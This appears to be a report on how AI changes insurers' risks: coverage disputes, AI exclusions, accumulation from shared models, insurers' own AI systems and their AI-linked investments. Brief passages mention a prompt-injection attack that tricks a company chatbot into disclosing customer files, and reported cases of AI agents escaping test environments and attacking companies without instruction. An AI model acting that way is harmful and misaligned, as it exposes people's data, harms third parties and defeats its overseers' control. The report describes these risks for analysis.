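The standard American general liability form covers bodily injury and property damage under Coverage A, and harms such as defamation under Coverage B. The AI injury claims now reaching the courts are mostly untested. Two suits were new in November 2026. One alleges that ChatGPT drafted a lethal poisoning plan in North Carolina, according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Sued Over Claim That ChatGPT Drafted Lethal NC Poisoning Plan* (2026). Love (2026) reported the other in *Google AI in School Triggered Teen's Mental Health Crisis, Lawsuit Says*, writing that parents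 in the same state had sued Google after their 13-year-old daughter spent months discussing suicidal thoughts with its AI.

Wolf River Electric, an American solar installer, has sued Google for defamation, seeking at least $110 million. It alleges that the AI summaries in Google's search results made false claims about its business practices. Rosanes mentions no ruling or settlement. A small business that published a similar AI-written falsehood about a competitor would probably claim under Coverage B.

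Product liability insurance covers harm from goods that the policyholder makes or sells. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) gives the example of a badly calibrated AI vision system on a production line, which could pass an entire defective run before anyone noticed. The insurer could then face thousands of identical claims instead of a claim over one bad unit.

Motor insurers encounter AI through driver-assistance and self-driving software. An injured person normally claims against the car's driver or owner, so the motor insurer often pays first and then decides whether to seek the money from the carmaker. If it succeeds, the loss moves to the carmaker or its product liability insurer, but this may take years, and the motor insurer has to fund the claims in the meantime.

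Cyber insurance covers a policyholder's own costs after an attack or data leak, such as restoring systems, and claims from people whose data was exposed. It would probably pay if a criminal typed instructions that tricked a company's chatbot into disclosing customer files, an attack called prompt injection.

It is harder to tell which policy covers theft by deception. The British engineering firm Arup lost about $25 million in 2024 after criminals impersonated its executives on deepfake video calls and persuaded an employee in Hong Kong to transfer the money. A claim for such a loss could involve crime, cyber and social-engineering cover, and Rosanes expects disputes over whether the transfer was voluntary. According to Chubb, many crime policies would not cover the loss if a company's own AI paid the wrong account by mistake, because they insure against fraud and not pure error.

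One incident can also lead to claims under several policies. An insurer that has sold a customer both cyber and D&O cover needs to add the two limits together when it estimates its worst case.

### Silent AI exposure

Silent AI exposure is insurers' exposure to AI-caused losses under policies that neither mention nor exclude AI. More than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) and co-authors from AI developers, insurers, brokers and universities. AIUC certifies and insures AI agents, so it benefits if insurers move these risks into specialist policies. The estimate is still plausible because hardly any specialist policies existed before 2025.

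The study argues that silent cover prevents the people who manage the exposure from seeing which industries depend most on AI, or which of their claims AI caused, because the losses are spread across many types of policy.

Insurers had a similar problem with cyberattacks. In 2017 the NotPetya malware disabled thousands of computers at the drug company Merck, which claimed $1.4 billion under property policies. The insurers invoked a war exclusion, but the New Jersey courts rejected that defense, and the insurers still contesting the claim settled in January 2024. By then much of the market had changed its policy wording. In a 2019 bulletin, Lloyd's, the London insurance market, required insurers to make clear whether their policies covered cyber losses. The new exclusions and endorsements took several years to spread across different types of insurance, according to Insurance Insider's *Is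 the market headed towards a second silent cyber problem with AI?*.

AI is usually harder to separate from other causes of a loss than a cyberattack on a factory is. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* that AI may be the cause of a loss, the tool someone used to inflict it, the product that failed or just part of the background. If an engineer uses AI to draft a report and misses an error in it, the client has both an AI loss and an ordinary negligence claim.

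Insurance Insider reports that competition is pushing down the price of liability insurance, which makes insurers reluctant to add exclusions that could drive customers away.

Excluding AI from new policies does not change the old ones. General liability policies usually cover injuries that happen during the policy year, even if the victim sues much later. An insurer that starts excluding AI in January 2027 could still have to cover lawsuits filed in 2030 over injuries from 2025.

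### What the new exclusions remove

Most American general liability insurers build their policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk. In January 2026 ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. In 2025 the insurer W. R. Berkley had introduced a broader, "absolute" AI exclusion for other types of cover.

| Exclusion | Where insurers can use it | What it removes |
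|---|---|---|
| ISO CG 40 47 | General liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| ISO CG 40 48 | General liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| ISO CG 35 08 | Products and completed work | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
| Berkley's absolute exclusion | D&O, E&O and fiduciary liability | Claims arising from any actual or alleged use, deployment or development of AI |

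The ISO forms define generative AI as a learning system trained on data with "the ability to create content or responses", according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Text and images clearly count as content. The factory vision system is a borderline case because it produces no text, but a court might regard its assessment of each part as a "response". The phrase "arising out of" could cause more disputes, since an insurer may argue that it applies even when AI was only one of several causes.

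Absolute exclusions reach much further. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a presentation to London insurers, includes one that opens like Berkley's and applies to the use of AI "by any person or entity". The exclusion applies to promises made by a chatbot, so it would exclude a claim like the one against Air Canada. It also applies to failure to detect content that someone else created with AI, so a firm could lose cover without using AI itself.

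It is unclear how many insurers use these exclusions. American regulators have approved more than 80 percent of the AI exclusion forms, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, but approval only lets an insurer attach the form to its policies. Joe Lam, who helped write the ISO forms at Verisk, said in July 2026 that he did not know how many insurers were adopting them, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). The insurance lawyer Alana McMullin had seen more filings and expected rapid adoption. No leading court case had yet shown how judges would interpret the exclusions.

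Some insurers narrow their cover in ways that are harder to spot than an obvious AI exclusion. The law firm Fenwick advises policyholders to also look for changes in definitions, base forms and application questions. An insurer assessing its own exposure has to read its forms just as carefully, especially if different offices have changed them at different times.

In October 2026 John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad AI exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Doyle said there had been very little claim activity so far and called for a better understanding of how AI risks accumulate. His colleague Nick Studer argued that AI is often just a new form of an existing risk and that nobody will be able to separate it from the other causes of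 a loss.

Marsh arranges insurance for businesses, so it has an interest in keeping their cover broad, but Studer's argument is strong for policies that insure everyday business activity. If most office work involves some AI, an exclusion for any use of AI could remove much of the cover an E&O customer thought it had bought. Lam replies that without exclusions some insurers would refuse to cover these customers at all. *Chubb CEO Greenberg* (Hemenway, 2026) reports that Evan Greenberg, Chubb's chief executive, expects a mixture of clarifications, exclusions and separate AI cover. He described AI liability as "not contemplated in casualty underwriting to date", which suggests that existing prices don't account for it.

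The uncertainty matters for an insurer's solvency even if the exclusions are good policy. An insurer that counts every excluded policy as zero exposure is assuming that the courts will uphold its wording, and Merck's insurers made a similar assumption that the courts rejected.

### Policies that cover AI expressly

A smaller group of insurers now sells policies that explicitly cover AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. Armilla launched a liability policy with backing from Lloyd's in April 2025. In September 2026, McGee reported in *CFC follows Beazley in launching affirmative AI coverage* that the insurer CFC had added AI cover to its intellectual property policy.

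Policies differ in what triggers payment. An "AI Incident" triggers Cowbell's policy for American businesses, on sale from 1 January 2027, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). Such incidents include an AI tool exceeding its authority, exposing data, producing inaccurate or unsafe output, or discriminating. The policy may then pay to investigate and correct the problem, replace money the AI sent to the wrong place, and cover charges an AI agent ran up in an uncontrolled loop. It can also pay other people's claims, including those for bodily injury.

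That trigger avoids the argument over whether a mistaken payment was fraud. But almost every AI system produces some inaccurate output, so insurers and policyholders are likely to argue over when an error becomes an incident and which resulting losses the policy covers.

Testudo, which sells generative AI cover through Lloyd's, mainly covers claims against businesses that use other companies' AI, such as a customer service chatbot. It excludes firms that develop AI or customize models for sale, according to Independent Agent. Its policy is "claims-made", meaning it covers claims made while the policy is in force. The insurer is therefore exposed to future claims for a much shorter time than under an ordinary general liability policy.

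Public information on coverage limits is poor. AgentInsured, an anonymous website, lists limits of $25 million or more per organization for Armilla and $9.25 million for Testudo. It also reports that Beazley and QBE cap AI-related payments under their cyber programs at roughly 10 percent of the policy limit. These figures are unconfirmed, and published prices are even scarcer. An insurer can estimate a starting price by multiplying the chance of a claim by its average cost. If a typical claim costs $200,000 and the annual chance is between 0.5 and 5 percent, the expected cost per customer is $1,000 to $10,000 before expenses and profit.

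Explicitly covering AI losses makes an insurer's exposure visible but doesn't reduce it. The cover could attract the customers most worried about their AI systems, and their worries may be justified. Some sellers try to screen for this. AIUC, for example, ties its insurance to a safety framework for AI agents (Fortune, 2025).

### One failure, many policyholders

Insurance works best when customers' losses are largely independent. They are not independent under accumulation, when a single cause produces losses on many policies at once. Leung and colleagues used insurers' public materials to compare 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products, policy types and exclusions. They concluded that dependence on a few large AI models was the one clearly new insurability problem. Their comparison reflects what insurers claim to cover, so it does not predict how much insurers would pay, but the conclusion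 about shared models does not depend on any particular policy wording.

In 2018 Lloyd's and the modeling firm AIR Worldwide estimated the losses if a cyber incident took a leading cloud provider offline in the United States for three to six days. Businesses would lose $6.9 billion to $14.7 billion, of which insurers would pay $1.5 billion to $2.8 billion. Companies now rely more on the cloud and buy more cyber insurance, so the same event would probably cost insurers considerably more today.

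In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. The modeling firm CyberCube estimated losses of $400 million to $1.5 billion under standalone cyber policies. No attacker was involved, and CrowdStrike released a fix within hours. Many cyber policies cover lost income only after a waiting period, which probably reduced the insured loss.

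An outage is obvious and starts a waiting period, but a faulty AI model could give subtly wrong tax advice for months while clients act on it. Their claims would fall under professional liability policies, which usually have no waiting period. Diversifying by industry would help insurers little if accountants, recruiters and software firms all used the same model. Even two customers with different AI suppliers could share the underlying model or cloud provider without knowing it.

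*Underwriting the Agent Economy* describes a scenario in which a severe AI event causes around $100 billion of direct losses. The scenario is illustrative and has no probability attached, and the share insured would depend on the policy wordings and limits in force. Rosanes reports criticism that such warnings may be overstated, given AIUC's commercial interest. For comparison, insurers lost more than $40 billion from the attacks of September 11, 2001, after which many restricted terrorism cover until governments provided a backstop.

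AI can also increase the number of ordinary cyberattacks. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used its Claude model against about thirty organizations, and that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. According to Saini, OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed by October 2026 that their agents had escaped test environments and attacked companies without instruction. Snape, in *How agentic AI raises fresh underwriting challenges in cyber insurance*, argues that insurers can no longer treat AI merely as a tool that strengthens human attackers. These incidents are good evidence that attacks need less human labor, but they don't show how much more often policyholders will claim, because defenders use AI too.

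Insurers can adapt to a gradual rise in attacks more easily than to a single large event. For example, an insurer with 10,000 cyber policies, a 1 percent annual claim rate and an average claim of $200,000 would pay $20 million a year in claims. If the claim rate doubled, the cost would rise to $40 million. That would be a serious loss, but most cyber policies last a year, so the insurer could raise its prices at renewal. It could not raise them in time if 2,000 customers claimed in the same week.

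### Sizing the exposure

An insurer needs to count its policies by how they treat AI and record each policy's limit, whether legal costs count toward that limit, and whether the policy covers past injuries or only current claims. General liability insurers usually pay legal costs on top of the limit, so a $1 million policy can cost the insurer well over $1 million even if the policyholder wins.

The insurer also has to know which AI systems and cloud services its customers share, and application forms are the natural place to ask. Hopkins suggests questions about who checks the AI's output, what training its users receive, how contracts divide liability and how the business protects the system from attack. These questions help an underwriter judge how careful a customer is, but they don't cover which model the customer uses or who supplies it. An insurer that wants to measure accumulation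 should add that question and repeat it at each renewal, because customers can change models quickly.

Take the California insurer whose 1,500 business customers use the same AI agent. Suppose it has since added exclusions to 600 of their policies and expressly covered AI in another 100, with a limit of $100,000 per policy. As before, a fault leads to $300,000 claims against one customer in ten.

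| Policy wording | Policies | Claims | Cost if exclusions hold | Cost if exclusions fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent on AI | 800 | 80 | $24 million | $24 million |
| Excludes AI | 600 | 60 | $0 | $18 million |
| Covers AI up to $100,000 | 100 | 10 | $1 million | $1 million |
| Total | 1,500 | 150 | $25 million | $43 million |

The exclusions save up to $18 million, but who benefits depends on the reinsurance. If reinsurers again pay everything above $25 million, the insurer loses $25 million with or without the exclusions, and the saving goes to the reinsurers. This assumes that the reinsurers treat all 150 claims as one event and that their contract does not exclude AI. If they can treat each claim separately, every claim may be too small to qualify for reinsurance, and the insurer could bear the whole $43 million, which is 43 percent of its $100 million margin above the company action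 level.

Reinsurance terms can matter as much as the wording of the policies. The insurer should check whether its reinsurance contract has an AI exclusion, how it defines an event, whether it caps total payments for the year and when it expires. If the reinsurer adds an AI exclusion at renewal, the insurer can be left bearing all of the silent exposure that the two used to share.

The chance that the fault happens at all is the least reliable number in the calculation. Lawsuits involving AI rose 978 percent between 2021 and 2025, and 137 percent in 2025 alone, according to a Gallagher study cited by Insurance Journal. But many of these cases concern patents and copyright, and a count of lawsuits does not show what insurers paid. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) reports another Gallagher study, in which one in five insurance professionals said their clients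 had already suffered AI-linked losses. This is compatible with Doyle's remark about very few claims, since each professional may know of only one loss and the client may never have claimed for it.

An insurer's own claim-free record can be even more misleading. Suppose none of the 1,500 customers has made an AI claim in three years. If their risks were independent, those 4,500 customer-years would be good evidence (at the usual 95 percent confidence level) that each customer's annual chance of a claim was below 0.07 percent. But all the customers depend on one model, so the insurer has only three years of evidence about a shared failure. If the annual chance of such a failure were 20 percent, the insurer would still have about an even chance of going three years without one. The insurer could not rule out even a 60 percent annual chance at the same confidence level.

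Having more customers would not solve this, and waiting would help only slowly because the technology keeps changing. Claims over a chatbot that answered questions in 2024 may be a poor guide to claims over an agent that moves money in 2028. An insurer can test a range of probabilities and use software outages and cyberattacks to estimate roughly how quickly losses spread. It can also start recording now, in each claim file, whether AI was involved and which model the policyholder used. If it did that throughout 2027, it would have a year of its own evidence by California's planning deadline.

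## AI and cyber risks in insurers' operations and investments

An insurer that excludes AI risks from every policy it sells could still lose money through its own AI pricing and claims systems, or through the shares and bonds it owns. Reinsurance helps less with these losses because it mainly covers policyholders' claims.

### How widely insurers use AI

In the United States, 92 percent of health insurers, 88 percent of auto insurers, 70 percent of home insurers and 58 percent of life insurers use AI or plan to, according to testimony the NAIC prepared for the New York State Assembly. These figures include companies that only plan to explore AI, so they overstate how many were using it. But the auto survey dates from 2022 and the home and life surveys from 2023, before insurers adopted most of today's generative tools. The newest survey, of 93 health insurers, found that 84 percent already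 used AI (NAIC, 2025).

Claims handling is the most common use of AI in property insurance. Of 194 home insurers, 54 percent used AI for claims, 47 percent for underwriting, 42 percent for detecting fraud and 35 percent for setting prices, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *NAIC*. Hilton's *NAIC survey* reports a similar pattern among auto insurers, with only a minority using AI for underwriting or pricing. The NAIC says the systems analyze accident photographs, estimate the final cost of claims, check a property's condition at renewal and score customers' risk. Among companies selling individual health insurance, 68 percent used or were exploring AI for prior authorization, in which an insurer approves a treatment before the patient receives it.

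Most of these tools are predictive, meaning they score or rank things. Generative AI came later and has spread quickly in Europe. The *Generative AI Market Survey* (2026) by EIOPA, the European Union's insurance supervisor, covered 347 insurers in 25 countries and found that nearly two-thirds were using generative AI, though mostly in trials. About 64 percent of the uses were internal, such as analyzing documents and writing code, according to DLA Piper's *EIOPA survey on GenAI and insurance* (2026). A mistake in an internal summary can still affect a customer if an adjuster relies on it.

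### What insurers have gained

The main opportunities in AI for insurers are lower expenses, fewer fraudulent payments and better predictions of losses. There is much more evidence that companies hope for these gains than of how large the gains are. Risk & Insurance's *Most Insurers Expect AI to Transform Their Business* reports that 68 percent of insurers in a survey by the rating agency AM Best named better employee productivity as a goal of their AI spending, but that returns remained elusive. Insurance Business' *P&C policyholders warm to AI tools, but not to AI decision-makers* reports that many insurance executives told the consultancy Accenture they had seen early improvements in claims efficiency and in their combined ratios (claims and expenses as a share of premium). These are executives' impressions rather than measurements, and Accenture sells AI services to insurers.

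The British insurer Aviva said that overhauling its motor claims work with AI saved it about £60 million in 2024, a meaningful sum even for a large insurer. However, Aviva calculated the figure itself, and it changed its working methods at the same time as its software, so AI may not account for all of the saving.

An insurer preparing its own assessment will find savings on expenses the easiest to measure. If an adjuster who handled 60 claims a month now handles 80, and customers don't reopen more of them, the gain is real. Savings from detecting fraud are harder to measure. Companies tend to count every suspicious claim they refuse to pay as money saved, but some of those claims were honest, and a tool that wrongly accuses more people would look more successful.

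Better loss prediction is the hardest gain to prove, because weather affects an insurer's results much more than a pricing model does. For the California insurer with $400 million of premium used in earlier examples, a one-point improvement in the combined ratio would be worth $4 million a year. If the ratio normally varies by about eight points from year to year, the insurer would need roughly 500 years of results before the change and 500 after it to confirm a one-point gain at the 95 percent confidence level. It would learn far more by using the new tool on a random half of its claims or renewals and comparing the two halves, where the law allows it to treat customers differently.

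Some of what an insurer gains from better AI predictions comes at its competitors' expense, so even a company that uses no AI has an AI risk to assess. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 homes that each cost it $2,000 a year in claims and 10,000 that each cost $3,000, but it cannot tell them apart and charges everyone $2,500. A rival with a better model offers to insure the lower-cost homes for $2,100 each. If all of their owners leave, the first insurer collects $2,500 for each remaining home but pays out $3,000, losing $5 million a year until it can raise its prices.

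### Losses from pricing and claims systems

A pricing error can be very damaging because it affects every policy the model prices. Suppose the California insurer's model sets home premiums too low, and the insurer collects $150 million in a year when it needs $160 million. The problem takes months to show up in claims. Under California's Proposition 103, the Department must then approve new home insurance prices before the insurer can use them. If corrected prices take two years to reach customers, the shortfall is $20 million, twice the $10 million that this insurer treats as material. Low prices also attract new customers, especially for the policies that the model underprices most.

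The best-documented loss of this kind was outside insurance, at the property company Zillow. It relied on algorithms to help it buy and resell houses, and in 2021 it wrote down their value by $304 million because it had paid more than it expected to recover. Regulators review many of the prices insurers charge in advance, a protection Zillow lacked. But a reviewer can miss the same pattern the model missed, especially if both rely on past losses.

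Claims systems can also wrongly deny claims, which saves the insurer money at first. A class action filed in 2023 alleges that UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, used an algorithm called nH Predict to cut off nursing care for elderly patients against their doctors' advice. UnitedHealth says the tool does not make coverage decisions. In February 2025 a federal judge dismissed several of the lawsuit's claims but let those for breach of contract proceed. A wrongful denial can cost more than the original claim, because California courts can award damages beyond the policy benefits, including punitive damages, when an insurer acts in bad faith.

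If the California insurer's photo tool wrongly rejects 2 percent of its 6,000 water damage claims a year, the insurer keeps $1.4 million a year that it owes to 120 customers. If interest, legal fees and damages eventually triple the cost of each of those claims, the bill is $4.3 million for each year the fault continues, and it passes $10 million in the third year. How quickly the insurer finds the error matters as much as how often the tool makes it, so a company that audits rejected claims every quarter has a much smaller exposure than one that waits for complaints.

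A model can discriminate unlawfully even without data on customers' race, because other data, such as the neighborhood or the age of the roof, may act as proxies for race. In a case filed in 2022, Black homeowners in the Midwest allege that State Farm's automated screening subjected their claims to more suspicion and delay than those of white customers. A federal judge let part of the case proceed in 2023. Existing insurance law applies whether a person or an algorithm makes the decision, as Sonnichsen, Oppenheim and Dunne (2026) point out in *Artificial Intelligence and State Insurance Regulation*, written for the NAIC.

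The known settlements are small relative to an insurer's capital. Lemonade, a home insurer that handles many claims by app, agreed in 2022 to pay $4 million over allegations that it collected facial data from customers' claim videos without proper consent. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest settled with Massachusetts for $2.5 million over an AI underwriting model that the state said disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants. Neither settlement would be material for the California insurer, but it could face a larger cost afterward if a court or regulator made it withdraw its model and reprice the business, or reopen years of claims.

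Insurers could also lose money if an AI supplier goes offline, goes bankrupt or updates its model in a way that changes the results without anyone at the insurer noticing. Most European insurers in the EIOPA survey had bought finished AI products or built on models trained by outside companies, according to GRC Report's *EIOPA Survey Highlights Rapid but Measured Generative AI Adoption*. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) reports that American regulators are considering a registry of companies that supply AI models and data to insurers.

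An outage costs little on a quiet day, but in the week after a wildfire the California insurer might have 2,000 new claims and no working system to sort them. Hiring outside adjusters at an extra $1,500 a claim would cost $3 million, and rival insurers with the same supplier would be trying to hire the same adjusters. The insurer should also check whether its customers use the model. If they do, one fault could lead to liability claims from policyholders and disable the system for handling them.

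Insurers save money by assessing claims from photos, but this also exposes them to fraud with AI-generated images. A customer can add a crack to a picture of an undamaged windshield or produce a convincing invoice for a repair that never happened. The insurer Allianz's British arm said that cases of manipulated images and documents rose by 300 percent between 2021–22 and 2022–23. Part of that increase could reflect better detection, and much of the editing at the time needed only ordinary software. Generative AI has since made such forgeries easier to produce and more varied.

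If 1 percent of the California insurer's 6,000 water claims were fabricated and it paid them all, it would lose $720,000 a year, well below its threshold. An organized group that discovered which pictures the system always accepts could cause much larger losses before the insurer noticed. The insurer could limit the damage by asking for the original image files or inspecting a random sample of properties in person, but this would reduce the savings.

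### Attacks on insurers and stolen records

Insurers hold medical histories, bank details and identity numbers, often for people who stopped being customers years ago. This may explain why insurance ranked ninth among industries for the number of data breaches but second for the number of people affected, according to figures from the security firm Kroll reported in *Third-party breaches hit more people than the numbers suggest* (Rosanes, 2026). Attackers often get in through a supplier. In July 2025, attackers tricked their way into an outside company's customer-records system that Allianz Life used and took data on most of the insurer's 1.4 million American customers.

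The most expensive known cyberattack on an American insurance group occurred in February 2024, when criminals attacked Change Healthcare, a UnitedHealth subsidiary that processes medical claims and payments. They used stolen login details to enter a system that lacked a second identity check, then deployed ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays. They also took data on about 190 million people. UnitedHealth paid a $22 million ransom and put the attack's cost in 2024 at about $3.1 billion, including lost business.

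The average data breach across all industries costs nearly $5 million, according to *Cost of a Data Breach Reaches Record $5 Million on Average* (Hemenway, 2026). An insurer that used this average would find its cyber risk below a $10 million threshold and leave it out. The attack on UnitedHealth's Change Healthcare unit cost more than 600 times the average. Few California insurers are close to UnitedHealth's size, so each should base its severe case on the number of records it holds. AI may also make severe cases more likely. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (November 2026) says that advances in AI are making cyber and operational risks a more prominent threat to financial stability.

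Encryption protects stolen data only until someone can break it. In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that unreleased AI models had helped them find mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies named no algorithms, saw no immediate threat to the public and said the newer post-quantum standards were unaffected. A life or workers' compensation insurer that keeps medical records for decades faces the risk that someone will copy encrypted files now and read them years later, so it should move its longest-lived records and backups to the new standards first.

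### AI in insurers' portfolios

American insurers owned $9.6 trillion of cash and investments at the end of 2025, according to *U.S. Insurance Industry's Cash and Invested Assets Grow to $9.6 Trillion* (Wong and Vento, 2026). The mix of assets varies widely by type of insurer, and so does the way AI could cause a loss.

| Share of portfolio, end of 2025 | Property and casualty insurers | Life insurers |
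|---|---|---|
| Bonds | 49% | 66% |
| Common shares | 32% | 4% |
| Mortgage loans | 1% | 14% |
| Other long-term investments | 6% | 7% |
| Cash and short-term investments | 10% | 4% |
| Everything else | 1% | 6% |

About half of the property and casualty insurers' shares are in their own affiliates, and shares in other companies make up roughly 16 percent of the portfolio. None of the investment categories identifies AI holdings. An insurer with an S&P 500 index fund is still heavily exposed to AI, because a few very large technology companies made up about a third of the index's value at the end of 2025.

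Regulatory accounts generally value traded shares at market price, so a fall in share prices reduces an insurer's capital at once. A property and casualty insurer usually records investment-grade bonds at what it paid, adjusted gradually toward the amount due at maturity. Their market price can drop sharply without changing the insurer's reported capital, unless it has to sell them or the borrower's trouble becomes serious enough to force a write-down. A downgrade can raise the amount of capital the insurer must hold before the borrower misses a payment.

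AI companies have become some of the largest borrowers in the bond market. The Bank of England expects hyperscalers, the companies that run the biggest cloud data centers, to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is more than double the 2025 total and about 8 percent of all bonds from investment-grade companies. An insurer that bought new investment-grade corporate bonds in proportion to the market would put about $8 of every $100 into AI-related bonds, even if it never decided to invest in AI. The Bank puts hyperscalers' total debts and off-balance-sheet commitments at over $4 trillion.

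Insurers also finance data centers directly. Typically, a separate company borrows money to build a data center, rents the building to a technology company and uses the rent to repay the lenders. The debt can look as safe as a loan to the tenant, but the lease may let the tenant leave early, and construction can run late or over budget. PropertyCasualty360 (2026) predicts that regulators will focus on these weaknesses. It cites a Moody's estimate that Amazon, Meta, Alphabet, Oracle and Microsoft have $662 billion of contractual obligations under data center leases. If one of them left a building designed for its own chips, the owner might struggle to find another tenant at the same rent.

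Many of these debts carry privately issued ratings that the public cannot see. The NAIC uses the ratings to decide how much capital an insurer needs against each debt, so a rating that is too high would leave the insurer with too little capital. Insurance Business' *Insurers are funding AI infrastructure* reports that regulators began examining ratings on insurers' data-center debt in June 2026.

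Data-center debt is part of a wider move into private credit, loans and bonds that do not trade on public markets. Life insurers held about $807 billion of very illiquid debt at the end of 2025, a fifth of their fixed-income investments, according to Moody's figures in Bloomberg's *US Life Insurers Held $807 Billion of Highly Illiquid Credit* (2026). According to the International Center for Law & Economics (2026), estimates of their private credit range from $289 billion to $1.8 trillion because insurers' accounts do not list it as a separate class. The center also notes that life insurers need long-lasting assets to match policies that may pay out decades later, and can hold investments they cannot sell quickly. This defense is fair as long as customers don't withdraw their money early. Even so, the NAIC's risk dashboard lists private credit as a significant risk for the industry, according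 to Debevoise's *NAIC 2026 Summer National Meeting* (2026).

An insurer can easily take on the same AI risk in several parts of its portfolio. Voya's *Insurance Themes* (2026) warns that an insurer might hold Meta's shares, its bonds, a private loan for one of its data centers and financing for its chips. Voya manages money for insurers and has an interest in offering to help with this problem, but its advice to add up exposure by company is sound.

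Some insurers add to that exposure by selling credit insurance, which pays lenders when borrowers default. In October 2026 Barclays was asking insurers about covering more than $10 billion of AI infrastructure debt, according to *Barclays Turns to Insurers to Hedge Billions of Data Center Debt* (Duarte and Shaw, 2026). HSBC was seeking similar protection, according to *HSBC Seeks to Hedge Data Center Debt With Credit Risk Insurance* (Duarte and Baigorri, 2026). In a survey by the broker Willis earlier that year, several sellers of such cover said they were near or at their limits for data centers. Those limits are reassuring about the insurers that set them, but an insurer that counts only the policies it has sold, and not the data-center bonds it owns, could be well past a sensible limit.

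In its November report, the Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and said stress in one area had become more likely to spread to others. Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI developer that then spends the money on its chips. A drop in demand would hurt both companies, and perhaps the lenders to the data center involved. The Bank did not predict a crash, and it noted that recent swings in AI shares had spread little to other markets, even though companies in the Nasdaq index lost more than $4 trillion of value in one week that month.

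### When AI disappoints, and when it succeeds

The Bank's warning is mostly about AI earning less than investors expect. In that case, shares in AI companies would fall, and some data-center borrowers might be unable to refinance their loans. But insurers could also lose money if AI works well. A software company, call-center operator or advertising agency that borrowed expecting to keep its customers could lose them to a cheap AI service. Private lenders have financed many such companies, particularly in software.

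Default figures alone cannot show whether this has begun. In the law firm Proskauer's index of 697 private loans, the default rate rose over two quarters from 1.84 percent to 2.73 percent in early 2026, according to Insurance Business' *US life insurers' private credit push is creating liquidity and concentration risks*. High interest rates could explain much of the rise. An insurer would have to assess whether AI could replace what each borrower sells, which takes more work than counting technology companies.

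An insurer could lose on its AI shares and its loans to software firms at the same time if models from many suppliers replaced those firms but competition kept AI prices low. Gains on AI shares could offset losses on loans to companies that lose business to AI only if AI companies kept the profits.

Suppose the California insurer has $40 million in AI-related shares, $30 million in data-center and technology debt, and $50 million in loans to companies that AI could displace. If AI companies do badly, the shares lose half their value and the insurer loses a fifth of the debt. If the other borrowers do badly, a fifth of the loans default and the insurer recovers half of the amount owed on them.

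| What happens | Loss on AI shares | Loss on data-center and technology debt | Loss on loans to displaced companies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI earns less than expected | $20 million | $6 million | $0 | $26 million |
| AI succeeds and its makers keep the profits | $0 | $0 | $5 million | $5 million |
| AI succeeds but its makers earn little | $20 million | $6 million | $5 million | $31 million |

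The loan losses are small here because most borrowers keep paying and lenders recover part of the rest, but a life insurer with ten times as much private credit and few shares would lose more on loans than on shares. For the California insurer, all three totals are before tax and leave out any gains on AI shares. The largest would use up almost a third of its $100 million margin above the company action level. If the insurer also had to pay the $25 million of claims from the faulty AI agent in the same year, it would lose $56 million, and its RBC ratio would fall from 300 percent to about 244 percent.

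## Projecting risks to 2030, 2040 and 2050

An insurer can estimate what a faulty AI agent or a fall in technology shares would cost it today because it knows who its customers are and what investments it holds. California's rule also requires projections for 2030, 2040 and 2050. Many of today's customers will have left by then, and few of the AI systems they now use will still be running.

### What insurers must project

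The California Department of Insurance's October 2025 draft requires insurers to include "projections for 2030, 2040 and 2050" in their analysis of their material risks and their strategies for reducing them. The June 2026 notice in the California Office of Administrative Law's register keeps these dates as the short, medium and long term. Insurance Journal's report on the final rule refers only to "the coming decades."

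Neither the draft nor the notice defines a projection, so an insurer might offer a dollar figure, a range or a paragraph of prose. But the draft describes the whole exercise as an analysis of "long-term additional capital needs," which suggests the Department wants figures where an insurer can produce them.

The requirements are stricter for climate risks than for AI and cyber risks. The June notice calls for stress tests of physical and transition risks at all three dates, so an insurer has to calculate how severe climate scenarios would affect its finances. For AI and cyber risks, it needs only projections and a response. An insurer could write that it expects AI claims to rise through 2040 without working out whether it could pay them. That would be a poor analysis, but neither version clearly rules it out.

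The October draft also lists material to accompany the climate stress tests. This includes the reasons for choosing particular scenarios, any sensitivity analysis (how much the result changes when an assumption does), the main uncertainties, how the insurer would respond, its capacity to adapt its strategy, and the exposure of its investments to catastrophes such as floods and earthquakes. But insurers have to submit these items only if they are already "in the insurer's possession." An insurer that tested its assumptions would therefore have to show examiners every weakness it found, while one that never tested them would have nothing to submit.

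The June notice leaves out this list, so it doesn't settle whether insurers must now do the work. Both versions require insurers to have a strategy for reducing AI and climate risks.

### How supervisors design climate scenarios

A scenario describes something that could happen, in enough detail for an insurer to calculate its losses. Unlike a forecast of what will probably happen, it doesn't need a probability, which makes it useful for risks that have no track record. In its 2025 workshop invitation, the California Department of Insurance said that international guidance treats scenario analysis and stress testing as both planning tools and matters for insurers to discuss with their regulators.

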